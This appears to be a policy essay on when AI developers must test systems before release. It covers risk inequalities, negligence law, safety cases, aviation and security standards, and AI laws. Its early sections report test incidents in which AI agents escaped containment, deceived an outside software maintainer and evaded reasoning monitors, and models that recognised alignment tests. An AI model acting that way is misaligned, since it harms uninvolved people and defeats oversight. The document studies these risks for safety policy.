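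The type of monitoring also matters. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. The Opus 4.6 case suggests that an agent also needs a way to give up.

Testers can stop sooner if they hear about one another's failures. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and disclosed its first incidents on 30 July. UK AISI's runs went wrong between those two dates.

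Consent is the hardest condition to meet. Nobody could have asked the maintainer's permission, because nobody knew which project the agent would choose. Van de Poel accepts substitutes for individual consent, such as public information and democratic approval. A government institute has some claim to democratic approval, but a mandate to test dangerous models is not permission to expose a particular stranger to one, and a private company lacks even the mandate. UK AISI later worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to notify users whom the model had contacted. It owed them that notice, but telling people afterwards can't replace consent. Testers who can't identify the people at risk have to rely on containment to protect them.

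The burdens also fell unfairly. Developers learned how to improve their products and the public learned something important about AI, but the maintainer had to fend off a campaign of deception, and a company unconnected to Anthropic's test lost records. Van de Poel's conditions include making harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensating people for it. A tester who takes such risks should therefore decide before testing how to repair any damage.

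### The price of realism

A tester can remove most of the risk by simulating everything, but a model that notices the simulation may behave differently. In UK AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether it would have acted the same way on the real internet.

A simple comparison shows how much danger greater realism can justify. Suppose a developer will release a system unless a test exposes it as dangerous. Let *d* be the chance that it is dangerous and *L* the harm it would then do. A simulated test exposes a dangerous system with probability *s*, and a realistic test with a higher probability *r*. But the realistic test also has a chance *x* of letting a dangerous system do the same harm during the test. The realistic test is certain to be the safer choice if

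$$d\,(x + 1 - r)\,L \;<\; d\,(1-s)\,L, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad x < r - s$$

If the simulated test would expose 60% of dangerous systems and the realistic one 75%, the chance of disaster during the realistic test has to be below 15% for it to be the better choice. The size of the harm cancels out because the same failure could happen in the test or after release, so a developer can't justify a riskier test just by pointing out how terrible a failure after release would be.

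The comparison assumes that the developer will release a system that passes. A developer willing to hold the system back can avoid both risks. The inequality also doesn't account for who gets hurt, so a test that satisfies it may still be unfair to the people it endangers.

For Mythos 5, a realistic test may have had little advantage over a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent could attack somebody unconnected with its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. It considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2%. On the real internet, it took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. A safe test could therefore have revealed the problem if somebody had thought of the right scenario. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never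 tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

Newer models make the choice harder. In the same scenarios, Claude Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. However, these models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Testers may want more realistic tests for such models, but the models' greater abilities make realistic tests more dangerous.

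Testers can make tests somewhat realistic without involving or endangering strangers. For example, they could let an agent download tools through a filter that blocks everything else, and hire people who agree to play the software maintainers. UK AISI is building controls that it hopes will preserve realism while limiting what agents can reach. Some models would still recognize that they were being tested.

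### Learning from a release

Hibbard wants testing done before deployment, and a release is a deployment. A developer might argue that release is the real test, because only real use shows how a system behaves. This is partly true, since some faults are so rare that they may appear only after billions of uses. The distinction between testing and deployment was also unclear in UK AISI's exercise, which was designed as a test but was also a small deployment with the filters off while the agents could reach strangers.

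Van de Poel would probably call both experiments. He considers a technology experimental while people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits, so a developer can't avoid the conditions by calling a release a product launch. Some releases can largely meet them. If a new model runs on the company's own computers, the company could offer it to a few informed users, watch what happens, and withdraw it if it misbehaves. The company can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

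Even a careful release exposes people who never chose to use the system, as the maintainer's case shows, and they can't withdraw. Exposing them is tolerable if the likely harms are small and somebody can notice them, stop them and make amends. A catastrophe would leave no chance for any of this, so a developer who suspects a system could cause one can't responsibly release it to find out.

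## What duty to test follows from the risk, who owes it, and when is it met?

If a developer has a proof about a system but could also test it safely, whether the developer must run the test depends on how likely the proof is to be wrong, how much the test could reveal, and what a failure would do to other people. The duty to test can be derived from expected harm, the law of negligence, or the rights of the people exposed to the risk. All three support testing dangerous systems when the tests place little burden on the developer, but they differ on whether a large benefit to some people can excuse a risk to others.

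### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a developer will deploy a system unless a test reveals a fault. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a fault that would cause a disaster, and *L* the loss if it did. The test costs *c* and detects the fault with probability *t*. With probability *f*, it raises a false alarm about a sound system, and people then lose *B*, the benefit of using it. The test reduces the total expected loss if

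$$p\,t\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,B$$

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents. The right side is the cost of the test plus the expected benefit lost to false alarms.

With the invented figures *t* = 0.5, *L* = 1,000, *c* = 0.5, *f* = 0.01 and *B* = 10, the inequality becomes 500*p* > 0.5 + 0.1(1 − *p*), so testing is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.12%. A proof therefore removes the need to test only if it brings the remaining doubt below that level. The hospital robot's maker could only bound its doubts at 8.1%, far above that threshold.

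The developer could also decide not to deploy the system at all, which brings neither benefit nor loss. Testing the system and deploying it after a pass is better than this only if

$$(1-p)(1-f)\,B > c + p\,(1-t)\,L$$

With the same figures, *p* has to be below about 1.84%.

| Chance of a fault before the test | Best choice if this is the only test |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12% | Deploy without the test |
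| 0.12% to 1.84% | Test, and deploy only after a pass |
| Above 1.84% | Do not deploy |

If the loss is 1,000 times larger, both limits become about 1,000 times smaller. Hibbard's premise about catastrophe therefore supports more than a duty to test. If the stakes are high enough, a developer with small doubts shouldn't deploy the system even if it passes the tests.

The same inequality shows when to stop testing. Suppose *p* starts at 1% and each new test would catch half of any faults that the earlier ones missed. Each pass roughly halves *p*, to 0.51%, 0.26%, 0.13% and then 0.07%. A fifth test would not be worth its cost, so on this reasoning the developer has met the duty after four passes. Repeating a test that a faulty system always passes would not count toward the four.

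Some people object that delay costs lives that AI could save. Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people already take such risks for lesser pleasures. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that prevented every death would save about 5 million lives a month. Suppose a month of testing has an even chance of detecting a fault that would kill all 8 billion people. The test saves more lives than the delay costs if the chance of the fault is above

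$$\frac{5\text{ million}}{0.5 \times 8\text{ billion}} = 0.125\%$$

or one in 800. If the AI would save only a million lives a year, the figure is about one in 48,000. Both calculations leave out future generations, which suits Decker, who rejects giving weight to people who may never exist. The objection is stronger against long delays. Ten years of testing could cost 600 million lives on the immortality assumption, and would be worth it only if the chance of the fault were above 15%. So the objection can limit how long a developer tests, but it is a poor reason to skip a quick test of a system that might kill everyone.

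### What negligence law requires

American courts weigh costs and risks in a similar way when they decide whether somebody took enough care. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The owner's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, explained that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that a barge will break away, the injury *L* that would follow, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

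$$B < PL$$

Hand's *B* is the burden of taking precautions, not the benefit of deployment. For a test, *B* corresponds to the whole right side of the earlier inequality.

An attendant could not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking loose, because the men who checked the ropes would have ignored any protest. But an attendant would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The owner's mistake was having no one aboard to find the damage in time, and an AI developer who skips a test makes a similar one. Hand added that the risk changes with circumstances, such as a storm or a crowded harbour. By the same reasoning, a test that was unnecessary for a weak AI system may be necessary for a stronger successor.

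A precaution is worth only as much as the harm it can prevent, which is why the earlier inequality includes *t*. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology applies Hand's formula to laws that require people to oversee AI, and criticizes these laws for assuming that the overseers can keep up with the AI.

The formula is harder to use for irreversible disasters. Nobody has accident records from which to estimate *P*, and courts usually enforce the duty by ordering compensation afterwards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A developer can release a withheld model next year but can't recall one already published for anyone to download. Waiting for a test can therefore be worth more than the formula indicates.

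Compensation also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable way and $1 trillion under the other. If the developer must pay for any disaster, careless or not, it has no financial reason to choose the safer way, because a disaster would take everything it has in either case. If it must pay only when it was careless, choosing the safer way might spare it from having to pay.

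Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law partly for this reason, but thinks no liability rule gives companies enough reason to prevent harms this large. In the earlier example, a company that could lose at most 50 of the 1,000 would have a financial reason to test only if *p* were above 2.4%, which is 20 times the threshold when everyone's losses count.

Liability can even discourage testing. A test report may show a court that the developer knew about a danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan suggests legislators could impose extra damages on developers who fail to investigate and disclose harms or to employ independent evaluators. But Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks in advance.

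### What developers owe the people at risk

Calculations of expected harm add up risks regardless of who bears them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares giving one person a 90% chance of being killed with giving each of 100 people a 1% chance. Someone who only minimises expected deaths must choose to endanger the one person, because the expected deaths are 0.9 rather than 1, but many people would find that unfair.

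Many philosophers think that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but it is hard to say which risks violate it. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that making toast carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, yet the neighbour has no right to live in a building where nobody makes toast. Counting only risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000, would leave out some acts that are plainly wrong. Suppose someone knows that one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers holds a single bullet, picks a revolver, spins its cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbour. The risk is only one in 600,000, but the act is still wrong, and it is hardly better if the shooter means no harm and fires only because somebody has offered a slice of toast as a reward.

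A threshold also makes it seem better to spread a risk over many people. In an example Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Dumping it in the pond gives one neighbour a one-in-1,000 chance of harm. Dumping it in the river gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance, which is below the threshold, but the chance of harming at least one of them is about 63%. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users is like the man if he chooses the river, so it can't justify a release merely by showing that the risk to each user is small.

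McCarthy concludes that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Critics reply that this weakens rights if wanting toast is a good enough reason to infringe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that others may override a person's right if the risk is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to drive.

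On either view, people who impose a risk need a justification they could offer to those exposed to it. The encyclopedia describes someone who throws a brick from a high building without first checking that nobody is below. Even if the brick is unlikely to hit anyone, the thrower has no excuse for the part of the risk that a glance would have removed. A developer who skips an affordable test has no better excuse, unless a proof has already settled what the test would have checked.

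This duty can be stricter than one based on expected harm. If the benefit of deployment, *B*, rose from 10 to 1,000, false alarms would forfeit more benefit, and the threshold for testing would rise from 0.12% to about 2.1%. The higher threshold may be acceptable if the people at risk also benefit. It would be hard to justify to the software maintainer who was deceived by an AI agent in UK AISI's test and bore a risk for other people's benefit.

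Häggström compares releasing a powerful AI model to a taxi driver wanting to jump the gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Santa Clara University's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* contrasts patients, who sign a consent form before an operation, with the public, which signs nothing before a company introduces technology that might kill people.

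Individual consent can't be the general rule, because anyone affected by a project could then veto it. Häggström therefore calls for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw nothing like this in 2025. Testing can't provide this consent, but voters need test results to give informed consent.

### Who has to test and who has to be told

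The developer has the strongest duty, because it creates the risk, profits from it and knows the system best. Under American law, as Lawfare explains, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only its customers.

A company that deploys somebody else's model has to test what it changes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200 by training it on a few harmful examples. Tools built around a model can also give it dangerous new abilities. The original developer's proofs and tests may not cover either change. The centre calls testing before deployment "necessary but not sufficient". It wants developers to provide safety guarantees before they build the riskiest systems, because thieves could steal a dangerous model that was never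 meant for release.

States have a duty to ensure that testing is done. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases an international obligation to regulate AI on the right to life. A state needn't run every test itself, but it can require tests from companies that might otherwise skip them to keep up with competitors. It can also represent people who have no influence over a developer. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes those who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it, and uses the political concept of domination to analyse cases where people are harmed by decisions they had no say in. An AI developer typically decides on the risk and benefits from it, but many of the people exposed have no say and don't benefit.

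This conflict of interest is a good reason to involve independent testers, but they are hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the leading outside testing organisations and make up much of their staff. Some probably still own shares in those companies. The testing organisations also need the companies' permission to examine their models, which gives testers a reason not to offend the companies. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but testers who own shares would still have a financial interest in the companies.

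Hibbard's demand for published results follows most directly from the rights of the people exposed to the risk, who can't judge a justification without seeing the evidence. They don't need every detail, so a developer can report that a model helped testers design a weapon without publishing the design. If expected harm is all that matters, the developer has to publish results only when doing so reduces it, for instance by letting other experts find mistakes in the tests.

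### Who has to prove what

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that they keep each major risk below a set limit. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. This would reverse the burden of proof that critics of a new technology often face, when they have to show that it is dangerous before anyone stops it. Regulators already require similar evidence of safety for infant cribs and nuclear reactors. A reactor's designers, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also puts the burden of proof on those who want to build AI with general intelligence.

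The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows *p*. If critics have to show that *p* is high, the developer can deploy without testing and has a reason not to look for faults. A developer that has to show that *p* is low can't deploy until it has evidence.

Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative risk limits, such as a one-in-100,000 chance that AI escapes human control and a one-in-1,000 chance of a sudden economic shock. They don't specify whether each limit applies to a year, a model or a company. This matters because a one-in-100,000 risk taken with each of 1,000 releases adds up to about 1%.

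Häggström raises the same problem with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's Faust parameter, the highest risk of human extinction the person would accept to get advanced AI. Aaronson's own is 2%, because he hopes AI could save humanity from other dangers. But if each new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Häggström doesn't state his own Faust parameter. He wouldn't object to a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup>, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street. A one-in-a-million risk of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously, but is wary of calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. In 2025 he put the risk from AI development well into double-digit percentages. Others would put it much lower, but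 he thinks developers should have to show that it is that low before deployment.

No developer could show by testing alone that a risk is as low as one in 100,000, because by the rule of three that would take about 300,000 trial deployments without a disaster. A proof isn't enough by itself either, because its assumptions need evidence. The developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use.

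Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how to build one. The developer defines the system and its setting, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and argues that neither the system's parts nor their interactions are likely to cause them. The developer can also estimate the probability that each claim is false and combine the estimates. Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent has less than a 0.1% chance of wiping its payroll database in a year. Its safety case might contain these claims, with invented probabilities:

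| Claim | Main evidence | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The permission checker blocks every forbidden request | Formal proof | 0.005% |
| The checker in use behaves like the model in the proof | Random tests that compare the two | 0.015% |
| The agent has no way round the checker | Attacks by a red team | 0.2% |

The chances add up to 0.22%, so the case fails. Nearly all the doubt is about other routes to the database, so a better proof would not make the case pass. The company has to close some of those routes or find better evidence that they don't exist.

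Clymer and colleagues think that proofs could be among the strongest evidence in a safety case, but they know of no provable property that would by itself show that an AI model can be trusted. They also recommend a way to test whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is hiding it, which is to train the model on examples of a related but harmless task and check whether it still fails.

A company may be tempted to remove other safeguards after a system passes a test, just as it may be after a proof. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of a fault that would cause a disaster, and a safeguard would stop 80% of those disasters, which leaves a risk of 0.2%. If the system passes a test that catches half of such faults, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.5%. If the company then removes the safeguard, the risk of disaster rises from 0.2% before the test to about 0.5%. A developer that wants to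 remove a safeguard should therefore first show that the safety case holds without it.

Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that regulators read it alongside the safety case, as if the system were on trial. They draw on Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. He recommended replacing safety cases with risk cases so that people would focus on possible failures. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking a system after release and withdraw its approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. The duty continues after deployment because users may find a way past the safeguards that no tester had tried.

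### When no adequate test exists

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If a system recognises every test, or if the only realistic trial would be the disaster itself, its developer can't have a duty to test it adequately. The developer might therefore conclude that it is free to deploy the system.

That doesn't follow, because the developer can still choose not to deploy. If the test in the first example detected only 1% of faults instead of half, it would never be worth running. But deploying the system untested would be better than not deploying it only if *p* were below about 1%. A developer who thinks *p* is higher has no duty to run the test, but does have a duty not to deploy the system, even to its own staff.

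Lawyers disagree about whether negligence law contains such a duty. Gabriel Weil argues that a court can't find a developer negligent if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be negligent, and quotes Lord Reid, a British judge, who wrote in 1951 that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan has found no case of dangerous AI behaviour in which a developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and OpenAI cited its testing.

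The reply works only where the risk is too large for the benefit, because forbidding deployment over *any* remaining doubt would rule out nearly all new technology. It therefore depends on an estimate of *p*, which people may dispute most when no adequate test exists. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström places it on developers and concludes that it is morally impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. Someone who thinks critics must first show a serious danger could accept the rest of the argument and still permit deployment.

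Physicists faced a similar choice before the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Some had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations indicated that this was very unlikely, but the physicists' report ended by recommending more work, partly because the argument lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Physicists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but Häggström objects that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. Their success doesn't show that they had enough evidence. A driver who takes a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse has acted wrongly even if the bridge holds.

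A developer may also argue that if it holds back, a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. If that is true, holding back prevents less harm than the calculation suggests. Häggström thinks this explains why companies take the risk but doesn't excuse it. Everyone who endangers people still owes them a justification, even if a rival would endanger them too. But one company's restraint may not protect them, so he wants binding regulation in the United States, where the leading companies are, followed soon after by international agreements.

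## Do existing rules let a proof take the place of a test?

Aviation regulators let engineers replace some tests of an aircraft's software with proofs, but never all of them. The main international standard for computer security requires both proof and testing at its highest level. The first laws on advanced AI have no rule about when a proof counts, and most don't strictly require a test either.

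### Aircraft software

Makers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011 that regulators accept as one way to comply with the law. It grades software by the harm a failure could do. If a failure could be catastrophic, engineers must meet 71 objectives, such as showing that the finished program does what its requirements specify. A supplement, DO-333, explains when they may meet an objective with a formal proof instead of a review or a test.

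*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation from shortly before the supplement came out, gives the basic rule that "some testing is always necessary", however thoroughly engineers use formal methods. They can still skip much of the testing. According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus used proofs for A380 software in 2002 to replace unit testing, in which engineers test small pieces of a program separately.

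Engineers who want credit for a proof have to justify its model. According to the 2011 presentation, the model must be a "conservative representation" of the software, meaning that it can do anything the real program can do. The proof of binary search would not have met this condition, because its model did not allow for Java's integers wrapping round when they get too large.

Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs compiled machine code. Engineers must therefore also show that what they proved about the source code is still true of the machine code, for instance by tracing each requirement from one to the other. According to Military Embedded Systems, this takes extra justification, particularly when the proof replaces unit tests. The step is difficult enough that FAS, a user group for the aviation standards, wrote a separate paper about it, *Formal Methods Objectives for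 Executable Object Code* (2020).

Aircraft software tests also help find code that no requirement explains. Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then check which code the tests exercised. If some code remains unexercised, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there. For the most critical software, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. Engineers then need at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

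A program can meet all its requirements and still contain code that does something nobody asked for, and a proof that it meets them doesn't reveal that code. When proof replaces these tests, DO-333 therefore has engineers show that the requirements are complete and that the program has no unexplained code or unintended flows of data. According to the 2011 presentation, engineers who use any testing to show that the machine code complies must still measure coverage the conventional way. A partial proof may therefore save little work, as Intel's engineers also found with processors.

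The tests still required are those that run the finished program on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because they check whether the proof's model of that computer is accurate.

American regulations also require flight tests before the authorities approve a new type of aircraft. If the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used, the tests must include at least 300 hours of flight. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one per 100 hours, so the flights mainly help to expose common faults.

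Even in aviation, engineers needed help to use these rules. In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write further guidance, because it expected DO-333 alone would not bring formal methods into everyday use.

### Computer security

The Common Criteria is an international standard, published by ISO/IEC, for judging the security of computer products. The highest of its seven assurance levels, EAL7, is called "Formally verified design and tested".

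Common Criteria (2012) requires the most testing at EAL7, the level that also requires the most proof. The developer must supply a formal model of the product's security policy, a formal specification and a formal outline of the design, and prove that they correspond. The developer must also test the product down to the details of its implementation. The evaluators repeat all of the developer's tests, whereas at the levels just below they repeat only a sample. They also attack the product as a highly capable attacker would.

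This makes sense because the standard doesn't explain how the most detailed description in the proofs relates to the product itself, so the tests and attacks have to cover that gap.

The standard describes EAL7 as practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits formal analysis. An example is a data diode, which lets data travel between two networks in only one direction. A permission checker for an AI agent might also qualify, but the agent's underlying model could not qualify with present methods.

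### Testing, publishing and auditing

Aviation and security standards specify what evidence a developer must produce. AI laws more often require developers to publish a plan for managing risk, or to hire an auditor to check that they followed it. Neither requirement guarantees that anyone tests a system before release.

| Rule or proposal | Must somebody test before release? | Who would test? | Could a proof replace the test? |
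|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code of practice | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Whoever the framework names | In principle |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with a yearly audit of compliance | The same | In principle |
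| White House accord | No dated commitment to do so | Not specified in the dated commitments | No test to replace |
| Amodei's outline | Yes | Government agencies or evaluators they license | Not as worded |
| Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not as worded |

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest duty to test. CGTN (2026) contrasts its binding rules with the mostly voluntary American approach. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, developers should carry out the evaluation particularly before they first put the model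 on the market.

Developers who sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to complete a full risk assessment before release and to bring in independent evaluators. They may do without the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Developers who don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way.

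A proof alone would not be enough, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing. A developer could submit a proof as further evidence, for example to show that a model's permission checker blocks every forbidden request, but would still have to test the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

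### When the test itself escapes the law

The EU Act requires tests but may not regulate how developers conduct them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before its release. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exclusion means the Act does not cover that year's escapes from test environments.

The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions" or models already on the market. Excluded work must still comply with other European laws, including those against hacking. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

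The limit on real-world testing may not help much with these incidents. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their agents inside a simulation, so they could argue that they never set out to test in the real world. The wording allows this argument, though it would be odd for a developer to avoid the law because its containment failed.

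The duty to assess risks from development is a better reply for models that the Act already covers. It is harder to apply to an experimental model that its developer may never sell. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which may show how far the Commission thinks its powers reach.

The exclusion is meant to protect research, and it is reasonable if a system can't affect outsiders before its release, which was a safe assumption about most software. If an AI agent can attack outsiders during a test, the law would need to regulate testing as well as require it.

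### American laws and promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month, but large developers don't have to adopt a framework or undergo audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

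Each law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the framework in Illinois must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it engages third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys a new model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the report summarises the assessments and the extent of "any involvement" by outside evaluators.

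These laws don't prescribe a particular test. A developer could write a framework that relies on a formal proof for some of the risks, and the law would then hold the developer to that framework. So these laws could let a proof replace a test, but only because they leave the choice of evidence to the developer. Unlike DO-333, they don't set conditions for the proof, so a developer could comply in full even if its specification was as faulty as the hospital robot's.

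Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins call the most significant departure from the other two laws. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditors' access and on publication of their results, which should make it harder for a company to hide that it neglected its framework. But this is a compliance audit, so it can confirm that a company followed its framework without showing that the framework is good enough. And because the audit is yearly, a company can release a model months before an auditor looks at how it did so.

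The three state laws cover models that companies use only internally. According to Wilson Sonsini, they all require developers to send a state agency any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This matters because a company's staff may use a model long before the public does.

California came closer to requiring tests with an earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

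At the federal level, testing depends mainly on agreements with companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Executive Order* (2026) lists a testing requirement in an order of 2 June. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in an open letter to President Trump, describes the resulting framework for reviewing leading models as voluntary and urges the government to publish it. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

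Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed the White House accord in September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to in December. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. By the end of January, each should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and an independent board committee should aim to meet. The list includes no test that a model must pass before release and no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

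### Proposals for compulsory tests

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted to go further and have outsiders examine the leading models before the public gets them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements, one of which is testing and auditing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It could also block training or internal use, so companies couldn't avoid the rule by not releasing a model.

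In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the securities industry regulates itself under federal supervision. At first, companies would voluntarily share their most capable models with the body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months and eventually keep some secret, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them.

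Under either plan, a developer with a proof would still have to submit the model for testing. This is sensible for most of what the testers would look for, because nobody knows how to prove, for example, that a model can't help to design a weapon. But Hassabis also wants to test whether agents try to get round their safeguards, and a proof about a safeguard could reasonably replace some of that testing. The standards body could decide for each objective whether to accept a proof in place of some tests, as aviation regulators do.

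Letting a proof take the place of a test would require much more detailed rules than anyone has proposed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a plan by OpenAI for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Without such details, developers could meet a duty to test with tests that reveal little. The aviation industry had used versions of its software standard for about three decades before it added DO-333, the supplement on formal methods such as proofs.

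### Too weak, too heavy, or too convenient

Critics say the voluntary measures let companies assess themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei now partly agrees. Stanton quotes him warning that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, since one company that defects can endanger everybody.

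Other critics fear that compulsory rules would burden harmless uses. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. The objection is fair for a rule based only on size, but less persuasive for models that can do serious harm wherever they run. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against heavy-handed regulation, but says the government should be able to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposed rules would cover only models above a set amount of training, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

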